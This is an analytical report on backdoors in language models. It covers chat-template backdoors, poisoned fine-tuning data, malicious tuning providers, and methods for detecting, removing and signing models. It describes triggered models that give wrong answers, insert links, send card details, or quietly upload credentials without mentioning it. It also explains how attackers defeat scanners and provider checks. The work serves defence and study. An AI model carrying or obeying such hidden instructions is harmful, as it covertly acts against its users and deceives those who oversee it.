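A language model receives a single stream of tokens, in which a chat template marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The template is a short program that runs each time the model does. It can test conditions and insert text, and GGUF files include it alongside the weights. Model developers usually publish full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed GGUF files that many people run. By April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million of these files, according to Fogel and colleagues.

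Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m. The altered template T′ behaves as follows:

T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Without the trigger, a backdoored chat template gives the model exactly the same text as the original template would, so the model's behavior doesn't change. A backdoor in the weights can only approximate this. With the trigger, the template puts the attacker's instruction in the position reserved for system instructions, which models learn to treat as authoritative.

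Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions: the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The altered template alone, or the trigger alone, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. One model, for example, answered medicine instead of the priesthood when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him.

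In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's link. The models did so in 90% of triggered replies when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the reply that a browser doesn't display, and 67% when they had to encode it. None of the models produced the link in the other conditions. The researchers repeated their tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected, since every engine runs the same template before passing any input to the model.

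Results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 68.9% of triggered tests with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to the way it reasons, not to any safety property. In most failures, Qwen either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning. Running out of room is accidental, but a defender would want a model to concentrate on the user's task, so they seem too quick to rule out a safety property. Their explanation also fits poorly with their argument, based on a correlation, that better models are easier to exploit because they follow instructions more faithfully.

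Two demonstrations show that ordinary use can trigger a backdoor without the attacker contacting the system. A shopping agent sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four trials that reached a payment form and in none of the three that did not. A coding agent inserted the attacker's script into a web application in all five trials in which a common developer request served as the trigger.

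Defences against prompt injection had little effect because they scan user messages and retrieved data for instructions, and the template adds its instruction outside both. Only one defence clearly reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B, from 83.0% to 36.2% on another benchmark, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

### How the three compare

| | Adapter | Merged model | Chat template |
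|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must publish | An adapter for a base model that the victim uses | A model with the same base as the victim's other models | A model file with an altered template |
| Effect of retraining | Can weaken the backdoor, which may return | Can weaken the backdoor | None on the template |
| Effect of replacing the part | Removes the backdoor if the adapter is still separate | Requires a new merge without the bad parent | Removes the backdoor |
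| What a person can inspect | Numbers that need special tests | Numbers, mixed with those of other parents | Readable text |

The template attack needs the least skill and no model training, but it is the easiest to find and undo. A customer can extract the template and compare it line by line with the one the model's developer published. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded, so the customer can't rely on the site to do this check.

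False alarms from a simple comparison of templates are less of a problem than Fogel and colleagues suggest. They object that there would be too many, because many organisations change templates for good reasons. But by their own figures, 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, about one for every 575 files, so a model-sharing site could review each template once and then recognise exact copies automatically. A customer would have even less to review, only the templates of the models it uses.

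Whether a template attack counts as a backdoor depends on what "the model" includes. The attack fits the earlier definition if the model is the whole downloaded file, but not if it is only the weights. In the second case, the earlier test would class the attack as a prompt injection, because a clean copy of the weights given the same hidden instruction would produce much the same result. Li and colleagues define fine-tuning attacks as those that change behaviour by updating the model's parameters, which a template attack does not do.

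The narrower view is better for choosing a remedy, because a template attack is closer to a permanently installed prompt injection, and neither retraining nor scanning the weights will remove it. But it reaches the victim the same way a poisoned checkpoint does, through a trusted download, so a company that assesses its suppliers has to consider both. The company should also test the file with the template it will use in production, because a tester who loads the weights with a clean template will miss an altered one in the file.

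## Fine-tuning through an API: who can attack whom

A company that fine-tunes through an API doesn't have to download a checkpoint, an adapter or a chat template from a stranger. The provider supplies the base model, trains it on the company's data and usually runs the result. Four attacks are still possible, and they differ in whom they harm and who could detect them.

| Attacker and victim | What the attacker can do | Who sees the training data | Who can inspect the tuned model |
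|---|---|---|---|
| Customer against provider | Upload data, choose some settings, query the model | Customer and provider | Provider fully, customer through queries |
| Data supplier against customer | Add examples to the customer's data | Supplier (its own part), customer and provider | Provider fully, customer through queries |
| Customer against its end users | Upload data and control the product around the model | Customer and provider | Provider fully, users only through the product |
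| Provider against customer | Change the data, training, weights or running model | Both, but the provider can make additions that the customer never sees | Provider fully, customer through queries unless it can download the weights |

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim gets from a supplier. Attacks by a data supplier or a provider are therefore supply-chain attacks. A customer who breaks the provider's rules is attacking its own supplier, so the usual advice about vetting suppliers doesn't apply. A customer who deceives its end users is a dishonest seller rather than a supply-chain attacker, unless another business builds on the product and passes the deception on.

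### Customers who break the provider's rules

Researchers have studied this conflict more than the other three. In the threat model of *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), a customer uploads input-output pairs, controls settings such as the learning rate, and wants the tuned model to give harmful answers that the original would refuse.

This attacker is the customer and the model's only user, and often has no use for a trigger because they want the model to comply whenever they ask. Li and colleagues would class the result as safety alignment drift rather than a backdoor. A hidden condition helps only to fool the provider. The tuned model can refuse ordinary harmful requests, and so pass a safety test, while complying under a condition that the attacker knows. Adoption and activation are then certain, since the attacker uses the model and supplies the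 trigger, and the main obstacle is the provider's checks.

Getting past a provider's checks is worth the effort only if the closed model is better for the attacker's purpose than the open-weight ones, since anyone can remove the refusals from their own copy of an open-weight model.

Harmless training data can cause the same drift by accident, so a provider that finds a tuned model unsafe can't conclude that the customer made it unsafe on purpose.

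### Suppliers who poison the customer's data

A poisoner who supplies data may need only a few dozen examples, doesn't need an account with the tuning service and may not know which service the customer uses. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to tuning on its Foundry platform, advises customers to start with 50 well-crafted examples but recommends hundreds or thousands for good results. One person can read 50 examples closely, but few customers will read thousands of recordings of an agent at work that carefully.

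The customer can't detect the backdoor from the usual training metrics either. Foundry reports the loss on the training data, the loss on a separate validation set, and how many tokens the model predicts correctly. Suppose a supplier delivers 5,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and the customer sets aside 500 at random for validation. About ten of those 500 will contain the trigger followed by the payload. The validation loss is calculated with the payload as the correct answer, so a model that has learned the backdoor will score better on those ten than a model that hasn't. A validation set from an unrelated source would avoid this problem, but it would contain no triggers and so would not reveal the backdoor.

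A second person may be able to test the model before anyone uses it. On Foundry, ordinary users can train models, but only owners can deploy them. However, an owner can set models to deploy automatically as soon as training succeeds.

Customers can also receive a tuned model from somebody else within the hosted service. Microsoft lets them copy checkpoints between subscriptions and use a tuned OpenAI model as the starting point for more tuning. If a contractor tunes a model in its own subscription and copies it to a client's, the client can't see the model's history, much as with a downloaded checkpoint, but it also can't examine the weights.

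### Customers who deceive their own users

A company can tune a model to benefit itself at its users' expense. For example, an insurance comparison site could tune its assistant to recommend a partner's policies whenever someone mentions a new baby. The users supply the trigger themselves. They have no access to the training data or the weights, and may not know which model they are talking to.

The company could get the same effect without fine-tuning by writing the bias into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product sends to the model. Fine-tuning mainly helps to conceal the bias from users who get the assistant to repeat its instructions and from new employees who read the product's code. The company might also add a condition that keeps the bias from appearing in a regulator's tests.

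The provider is the only outsider with good evidence, because it receives training examples that show the behaviour. But it has little reason to look for them, since recommending one insurance policy over another is not obviously harmful.

Google's newest monitoring tool doesn't help these users. Since November 11, 2026, resellers and apps with many users have been able to attach an anonymous label for each user to their Gemini requests, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google can then act against one abusive user without suspending the company's whole project. But if the company itself is the offender, Google can use the labels only to see which users it has deceived.

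### What a provider can check

A provider can screen the data, constrain the training, test the tuned model and monitor its use. Published versions of these safeguards mostly target harmful content, so they protect the provider from its customers better than they protect customers from their suppliers.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic screen of the data customers use to tune GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4. Before training starts, it checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If any content exceeds a severity threshold that the customer can't change, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible.

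Researchers have got harmful training data past this kind of screening. The screening has a more basic problem when an attacker has poisoned a customer's data, because a payload such as sending order details to the wrong address fits none of the four categories.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs different screening because the customer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers instead of the answers. Google Cloud lets customers combine up to 16 scoring functions and recommends only dozens to a few hundred prompts. Filtering the text of those prompts can't show which answers the scoring will reward, so the provider also has to examine the scoring functions and the tuned model's behaviour.

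A provider might constrain training by adding its own examples of safe behaviour to every job. This should help a model keep its refusals, but it would do little about a backdoor, because the added examples don't contain the trigger. Training only an adapter, as Microsoft does on Foundry, doesn't prevent backdoors either, since an adapter can carry one. Some services also offer training without such constraints. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises that customers write the training loop themselves, which leaves the company little room to add its own examples.

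After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories. Customers can't deploy a model that does so too often. Customers who pause a job must also wait for a safety evaluation before deploying the unfinished model.

This test suits damage that shows up in ordinary conversation. Whether it can find a backdoor depends on how common the trigger is. Suppose the test runs 1,000 conversations and the trigger is a topic that comes up in one conversation out of 500. The chance of it coming up at least once is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. For a phrase that occurs in one conversation out of a million, the chance is about 0.1%. Even if the trigger came up, the test would count the payload only if it fell into one of the four categories.

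Microsoft keeps only the final result of these checks, deployable or not deployable. This is good for the customer's privacy, but an investigator who later suspected a backdoor would have no record of the model's outputs during the checks.

Monitoring has the best published results, although they concern customers who break the rules. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* compares three kinds of monitor. One is a separate model, which no customer has tuned, that reads the requests. Another is the tuned model itself, which has the obvious weakness that the attacker may have trained it to judge wrongly. The third is a probe, a small classifier that reads the tuned model's internal values. If h is the list of internal values at the last token of a request, a common form of probe computes

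p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. The provider raises an alarm when p passes a chosen threshold.

The researchers tested the monitors on six harmless fine-tuned models and seven harmful ones. The probes detected attacks with over 99% accuracy, including kinds of attack they had not been trained on, and outperformed the other two monitors. A probe trained on some fine-tuned versions of a model also worked on others, so a provider would not need a new one for every customer. The false alarm rate was low to moderate, which could still be a nuisance for a service that handles millions of legitimate requests.

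Such a probe would probably miss the attack by a data supplier. It learns to recognise harmful requests, but in this attack the customer's users make innocent requests and only the response is harmful. The provider could train a probe on harmful responses, but it would need examples of payloads that resemble the real one. The researchers also found at least 100 separate directions in the model's internal values that could each distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They warn that any single probe may therefore miss some kinds of harm.

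Providers have the base model, the tuned weights and the training data, a combination few other defenders have, but these safeguards don't make full use of it. When a service trains adapters, the provider could compare the model's behaviour with and without the adapter, as Lelle did, and report suspicious differences to the customer. It would still need to combine several checks, because in Li and colleagues' experiments, defences designed for one phase of the fine-tuning lifecycle rarely worked on attacks from another.

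### Providers who tamper with the customer's model

A malicious provider has the strongest position of the four attackers. It can change anything about the model at any time, while its customer may only be able to send prompts and read the replies. In Microsoft's serverless service, for example, a tuned model is available only to the customer who ordered it, but that customer can't download it.

Providers' published assurances are mostly about confidentiality. Microsoft promises not to use customers' tuning data to train other models unless they direct it to. Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* that customers' proprietary data stay inside its secure environment. Neither promise covers whether the tuned weights reflect only the customer's data. Microsoft also offers to encrypt stored models with a key that the customer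 manages. This protects against an intruder who copies the files, but the host still has to decrypt the weights to run them.

A backdoor would be an odd choice for a provider that wanted to cheat a customer it was still hosting. The provider could more easily read the data, insert a hidden instruction before selected requests, or send those requests to a different model, all without changing the tuned weights. A backdoor makes more sense for an employee who can reach the training system but not the system that runs the finished model. It also makes sense for a provider whose customer plans to download the weights and leave, because the backdoor would still be in them. Customers are still better off downloading the weights, since they can then examine them and are no longer exposed to the simpler attacks.

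The provider may be two companies. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers with no live connection to OpenAI, and does not share customers' content with the models' developers. If that is right, OpenAI can't read the training data of a customer on Microsoft's platform or alter the tuned model. A backdoor already in the base weights would still reach the customer.

A customer who suspects tampering can run the same job twice. On Foundry, two jobs with the same data, settings and random seed should give the same result, with rare exceptions. A difference might expose tampering with one run, though not a provider that tampers with every run in the same way. If the base model has open weights, the customer can repeat the job with a competing host and compare the models' answers. Two honest hosts would produce slightly different models, so the customer has to look for differences in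 behaviour, and could easily miss one that appears only with a rare trigger.

This threat is plausible because the provider has access to the customer's tuned model. None of the incidents described earlier involved a provider altering a customer's model, and a provider caught doing so could lose its business. These are good reasons to think such attacks are rare, but they give less assurance about individual employees.

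### Which models customers can still tune

OpenAI has already closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and will accept the last jobs on January 6, 2027. Eight days later, it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, along with every model that customers have fine-tuned from them. Attackers therefore have little time left to exploit a backdoor in one of these models, although OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

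OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the closure. Its email to developers linked the decision to its newest models, according to the software company Tessl. Tessl attributes the change to frontier models reducing the need for fine-tuning. The closure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had found its safeguards inadequate.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning for closed models, but mostly old or small ones. In May 2026, Microsoft's list included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in a private preview. The list may have shrunk since, because Microsoft had scheduled GPT-4.1 for retirement on October 14, 2026. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee writing as davevoutila (2026) had earlier promised existing customers more time to train both models. Amazon Bedrock offers fine-tuning for Amazon's own Nova models and only one Anthropic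 model, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

Google is the main exception. On November 20, 2026, it made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. It also offers reinforcement fine-tuning for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Its November announcements of the newer Gemini 4 models do not include tuning among the many features they list. Google runs the tuned Gemini model, and the customer's software sends requests to it at an address called an endpoint.

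Hosted tuning of open-weight models is much easier to find:

- Amazon's SageMaker AI added 12 such models in March 2026, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).
- Google tunes open models such as Llama 3.1 and lets customers choose between an adapter and full fine-tuning, as Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* sets out.
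- Thinking Machines Lab dropped the waiting list for its service in December 2025 and added Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, as it announced in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*.
- Together AI tunes Qwen, GLM and Kimi models into what it calls "custom models you own".

Owning a model does little for security unless the customer can also download it, so a customer should confirm the right to download the weights before uploading any data. Once the customer runs the weights elsewhere, the provider can no longer monitor the model, and the customer must do so itself.

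The move towards open-weight models changes the relative threat of the four attacks. Rule-breakers have less reason to defeat a tuning service's checks on a closed model from 2024 when they can tune a newer open model themselves. Customers can more easily expose tampering by a provider, because they can repeat the tuning job elsewhere. Data suppliers are as dangerous as before, because customers who switch services take the poisoned data with them.

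Customers who switch also take on the risks of a published checkpoint. The models Amazon added in March include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama. A customer who tunes it depends on Meta, DeepSeek, Amazon and whoever supplied the tuning data.

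## What the defender is assumed to know: detection, removal and provenance

Each method for detecting backdoors assumes that the defender has particular evidence, so a method with excellent published results can fail for a defender who lacks some of it.

| What the defender has | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Feed replies back in until the payload appears |
| The agent's commands | Check each command before it runs |
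| The weights | Look for memorised poisoned examples, or search for text that changes the model's behaviour |
| The weights and a clean model | Look for prompts that the two models process differently |
| The weights, the base model and clean fine-tunes of it | Look for tokens that the suspect fine-tuning affected unusually strongly |
| The weights, the base model and examples of normal use | Flag tasks that make unusual use of the changed weights |
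| The training data | Screen the examples, though general-purpose guardrails miss most poison |
| The payload | Search for the trigger |
| The trigger | Train the model to ignore it |

### Testing a model from the outside

A tester who can only send prompts has to find the trigger by chance. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* describes a way to make this more likely. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends each reply back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, which may include the trigger.

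The researchers planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and started 20 chains on each. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) produced a payload, but they exposed five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for just one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. On the six clean originals, two of 120 chains raised a false alarm.

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, whose backdoored version raised only one alarm. The test therefore did not distinguish those two models, which leaves four convincing detections out of six. Stopping each chain after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided the false alarms, but that limit was derived from the same results and needs a new test.

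The conditions also favoured the defender. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so text that drifted towards that data was likely to reach a backdoor example. Software could search for the payloads because they were explicit labels naming a type of attack. A tester would find it much harder to recognise payloads such as wrong answers or subtle flaws in code.

A company that runs an agent can also check the commands it issues, even without access to the model. The agents in *SilentCall* upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. In the main tests, none of their replies mentioned the upload, so a user who read only the replies would have missed it.

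The researchers built a two-stage monitor for such agents. A small classifier rates how dangerous each command looks, then a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the commands rated most dangerous. The classifier alone caught every malicious command but flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the second stage cut that to 1.73% without missing any malicious commands. However, every malicious command was the same upload, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other payloads.

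Raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, can expose this backdoor without the trigger. At a temperature of 1.2, one *SilentCall* model attempted the upload in 1.28% of untriggered requests. At that rate, 500 independent requests would have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.9872^500) of producing at least one attempted upload. Reinforcement learning that penalised untriggered uploads cut the rate to 0.66%, but the chance over 500 requests would still be 96%. As with the monitor, the defender has to recognise the malicious command when it appears.

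### Searching the weights for memorised poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that needs the model's files but no clean copy, training data, or knowledge of the trigger or payload. It works in stages:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned examples from their training data, including the trigger.
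2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments of text that recur in them.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.

The third stage looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output changes sharply and becomes more predictable. The scanner measures predictability with entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible continuation. Entropy is 2 bits when four continuations are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

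The scanner doesn't always have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed a closer match.

According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. When the payload was insecure code, which differs from one request to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed payloads and may miss other types of backdoor.

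The method also assumes that the model learned the backdoor from poisoned examples and memorised some of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested this on one of its own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Its backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, so there may be no recurring phrase to extract. An attacker who edits weights directly, as in SteerEdit, may leave even less for the scanner to find.

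### Comparing the suspect with clean models

Khilar reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The defender needs the base model, a trusted reference model and at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in the reference, and let x be the matrix's input when the base model reads a given token. The size of ΔWx shows how much the suspect's fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token.

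These raw sizes are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78 in their scores. Khilar therefore compares each token's score σ with its mean μ and standard deviation s across pairs of clean models:

z = (σ − μ)/s

If a token scores 5 in the suspect, and the clean pairs average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then z is 6. The method calculates z at several places in the early layers and returns the word-like token with the highest value.

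Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model families, the top token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 was part of the trigger. A simpler version only decides whether a model has a backdoor. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models when some of them had been trained at a different learning rate. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

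The largest of these models had about 500 million parameters, and Lelle's weight test for adapters worked well on a small model but poorly on one with 7 billion. An attacker who knows the trigger-search method can also defeat it. Khilar added a penalty to the attacker's training that kept the trigger's score low. The backdoor still worked every time, clean accuracy didn't change, and the method no longer returned a trigger token for either of the two backdoors tested.

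Watch the Weights, a 2025 method, also starts from the difference between the suspect model and its base model, but it monitors the model during use. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then records how strongly the model's activations align with those directions on a set of normal tasks. It flags a new task if the alignment falls outside the recorded range.

According to Khilar, the method's creators reported that it caught 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false positives. When Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their backdoored agents, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on tau-Bench and 100% on WebArena.

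They blame the false alarms on the examples of normal use. For tau-Bench, they took 1,000 examples from the clean fine-tuning data. These were mostly general tool use, so legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal. This explanation is less convincing for WebArena, because its 10,000 examples came from the same simulated websites as the test tasks. If a mismatch caused those false alarms too, a defender would need examples very close to the agent's actual work, and a company deploying a new agent may not have any.

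Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the suspect model's base model. The defender takes any clean model, possibly from another family, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal values on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

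This method works very well if the defender tests the trigger itself. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. But a defender will usually have only related prompts, and these near misses scored just 3.7 standard deviations above. For a backdoor that responds to racist prompts, near misses scored only about half a standard deviation above. The researchers also wrote some trigger-related topics into their test collection by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include them. The method ranks prompts to investigate, so somebody still has to decide whether the top ones reveal a backdoor.

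Knowing the payload may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for semantic triggers, such as the year being 2028, in models whose payload they knew. The search worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### What a false positive rate means when backdoors are rare

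Suppose a model-sharing site scans 100,000 checkpoints, 100 of which contain a backdoor. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

With a detection rate of 87.8%, as for Microsoft's scanner on fixed payloads, the site finds about 88 of the 100 backdoored models. The number of false alarms depends on f:

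| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 20.6% | 20,579 | 0.4% |

The scanner's published results are compatible with every row. Even if its true false positive rate were 20.6%, it would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models (0.794^13). To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

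False alarms from this scanner are fairly quick to resolve, because each one comes with a suspected trigger that a person can try. If a method returns only a score, the site has no trigger to test, and each false alarm could take hours to investigate.

A scanner's usefulness depends as much on the share of models that are backdoored as on its error rates. If a company has reason to think that one in ten of the models it is considering has a backdoor, 91% of alarms are genuine at a 1% false positive rate. A scanner that is impractical for a whole site can therefore still be useful for a short list.

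A clean scan also gives only partial reassurance. With a 1% false positive rate, about 12 of the 98,913 models that passed would still be backdoored, or one in 8,100, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. That improvement applies only to the types of backdoor the scanner can detect.

The rates in Watch the Weights apply to tasks instead of models. If 10 of 10,000 tasks contained the trigger, its tau-Bench rates would produce 10 true alarms and about 9,690 false ones. A flagged task would have a 0.103% chance of containing the trigger, compared with 0.1% for a task chosen at random. The perfect detection rate is almost useless here, since flagging every task would also achieve it.

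### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model on examples that pair it with normal behavior. A defender who finds the part of the model that detects the trigger may still be unable to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger, and found that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Khilar similarly found that restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

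*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a method for defenders who don't know the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a trigger and response they choose, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also disables the attacker's backdoor.

In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters, planting a second backdoor as a defense removed about 56% of the attacker's backdoors. Others survived fully or partly, and in some cases the attacker's trigger began to produce the defender's response.

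The next step removed most of the remaining backdoors, but its success depended on how the researchers trained the model to respond to the defender's trigger. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 tests when they trained the model to continue its task, but in only 14 of 18 when they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action. The first method reduced success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

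Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When there were two to four, planting the defender's backdoor removed only 36% of them, but then training the model to ignore the defender's trigger brought 19 of 21 below 5%. The 87% (52 of 60) in the paper's summary comes from tests in which the defender already knew one of the attacker's triggers.

The experiments probably make removal look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers trained the model to produce a fixed phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, using the same phrase for triggers of the same type, such as two city names. The original backdoor never survived intact when the defender's trigger was of the same type as the original trigger. The researchers attribute this to the shared phrase, but a real attacker has no reason to use the defender's phrase.

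The defender also can't check whether the method worked without the attacker's trigger. Traces of trigger recognition remained in one treated model even after its behaviour returned to normal. Further training might reactivate such a backdoor, as *Suppression Is Not Erasure* found for backdoored adapters.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, weaken the neurons that a backdoor uses. Their method first searches for short strings that make the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. It then compares each neuron's average activation with the string, T, and without it, N. For positive activations, it selects a neuron if

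T − N > η and (T − N)/N > λ

where η and λ are chosen thresholds. With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron that rises from 3 to 5 qualifies, while one that rises from 10 to 11.5 does not, because the increase is only 15%. The method then scales down the selected neurons' weights.

Across five models and four types of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 65.18% to 2.90% with the strings the search had found, and to 2.52% with the attackers' original triggers. The method altered about 0.1% of neurons and kept about 97% of ordinary performance. The average rate was still 22.61% after safety fine-tuning and 52.27% after compression to 4 bits, so neither is a dependable substitute. The pruned Llama-2 model still complied in 10.45% of tests with the original triggers, which is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

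These results depend on the success rate of the attacker's original trigger, which a real defender would not know. The search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as that trigger. The defender could pick a fixed threshold instead, but the reported results don't show how well that would work. The method also assumes that the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. If the trigger instead makes an agent secretly copy a password during an ordinary task, there is no refusal for the search to overcome.

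### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable, in the sense that no efficient algorithm can tell whether a model contains one noticeably better than by guessing. They gave separate constructions of backdoors that are undetectable to defenders who can only query the model and to defenders who can read its weights.

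If the defender can only query the model, the attacker can add a check that changes the output when the input contains a valid digital signature. A tester without the attacker's secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the change, so they have practically no chance of finding an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. In principle this works for any model, including a language model, but a defender who reads the model file might find the check.

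The construction for defenders who can read the weights uses a simple two-layer network whose first layer contains random numbers that training never changes. Each unit in that layer computes

cos(2π(w·x + b))

where x is the input, w is a list of random numbers and b is one more. An honest developer draws w from a normal distribution. The attacker instead chooses a secret direction s and draws each w so that w·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts the angle by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of every unit and so changes the network's answer. Without knowing s, telling the attacker's numbers from honest ones means solving a problem called Continuous Learning with Errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do.

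This second proof does not cover language models, because all their layers are trained and none is left random. Khilar's review of later work lists similar results for pretrained image models, including vision transformers, which are close in design to language models. It would be unwise to rule out further extensions.

In all these proofs, the attacker constructs the weights. An attacker who only supplies poisoned data needs the model to learn to recognise the trigger during the victim's training. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a trigger check too complex for a defender to reconstruct would also be too complex for the model to learn from examples. If that is right, the proofs matter mainly for models from an untrusted publisher or contractor, and much less for models trained on poisoned data.

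The proofs also apply only to finding a backdoor before it activates. A monitor that checks an agent's commands can still block the payload, no matter how well the attacker has hidden the trigger.

### Signing and provenance

A defender can check where a model file came from even if they can't tell what the model has learned. The publisher computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. The customer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed this exact file.

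Signing lets customers detect whether a file was altered on its way to them. It also protects against an attacker who takes over the publisher's account, provided the signing key is kept elsewhere. It gave no protection in the Red Hat attack, where the malicious packages carried authentic signatures. A model with a valid signature can also contain a backdoor, either because the publisher planted it or because the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

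Besides a signature, a provenance record can list the hashes of the base model, training data and training code, along with who ran the training and when. This helps with detection because Khilar's method requires the defender to know which base model to compare against. It also lets a company that learns of a poisoned dataset find every model trained on it.

However, the record is a claim by its signer, and a dishonest contractor can falsify it. Even if the record is accurate and identifies the dataset precisely, nobody may have noticed the 100 poisoned examples in it.

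Customers also have to use this information when they run the model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, a blog commentary on the removal study, points out that the coding tool Codex CLI has no built-in way to check a model's weights against a known hash or record which checkpoint produced each session's output. A company that later learned of a backdoor in one of its checkpoints would need its own records to work out which code to review.

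## Which deployment pipelines are exposed

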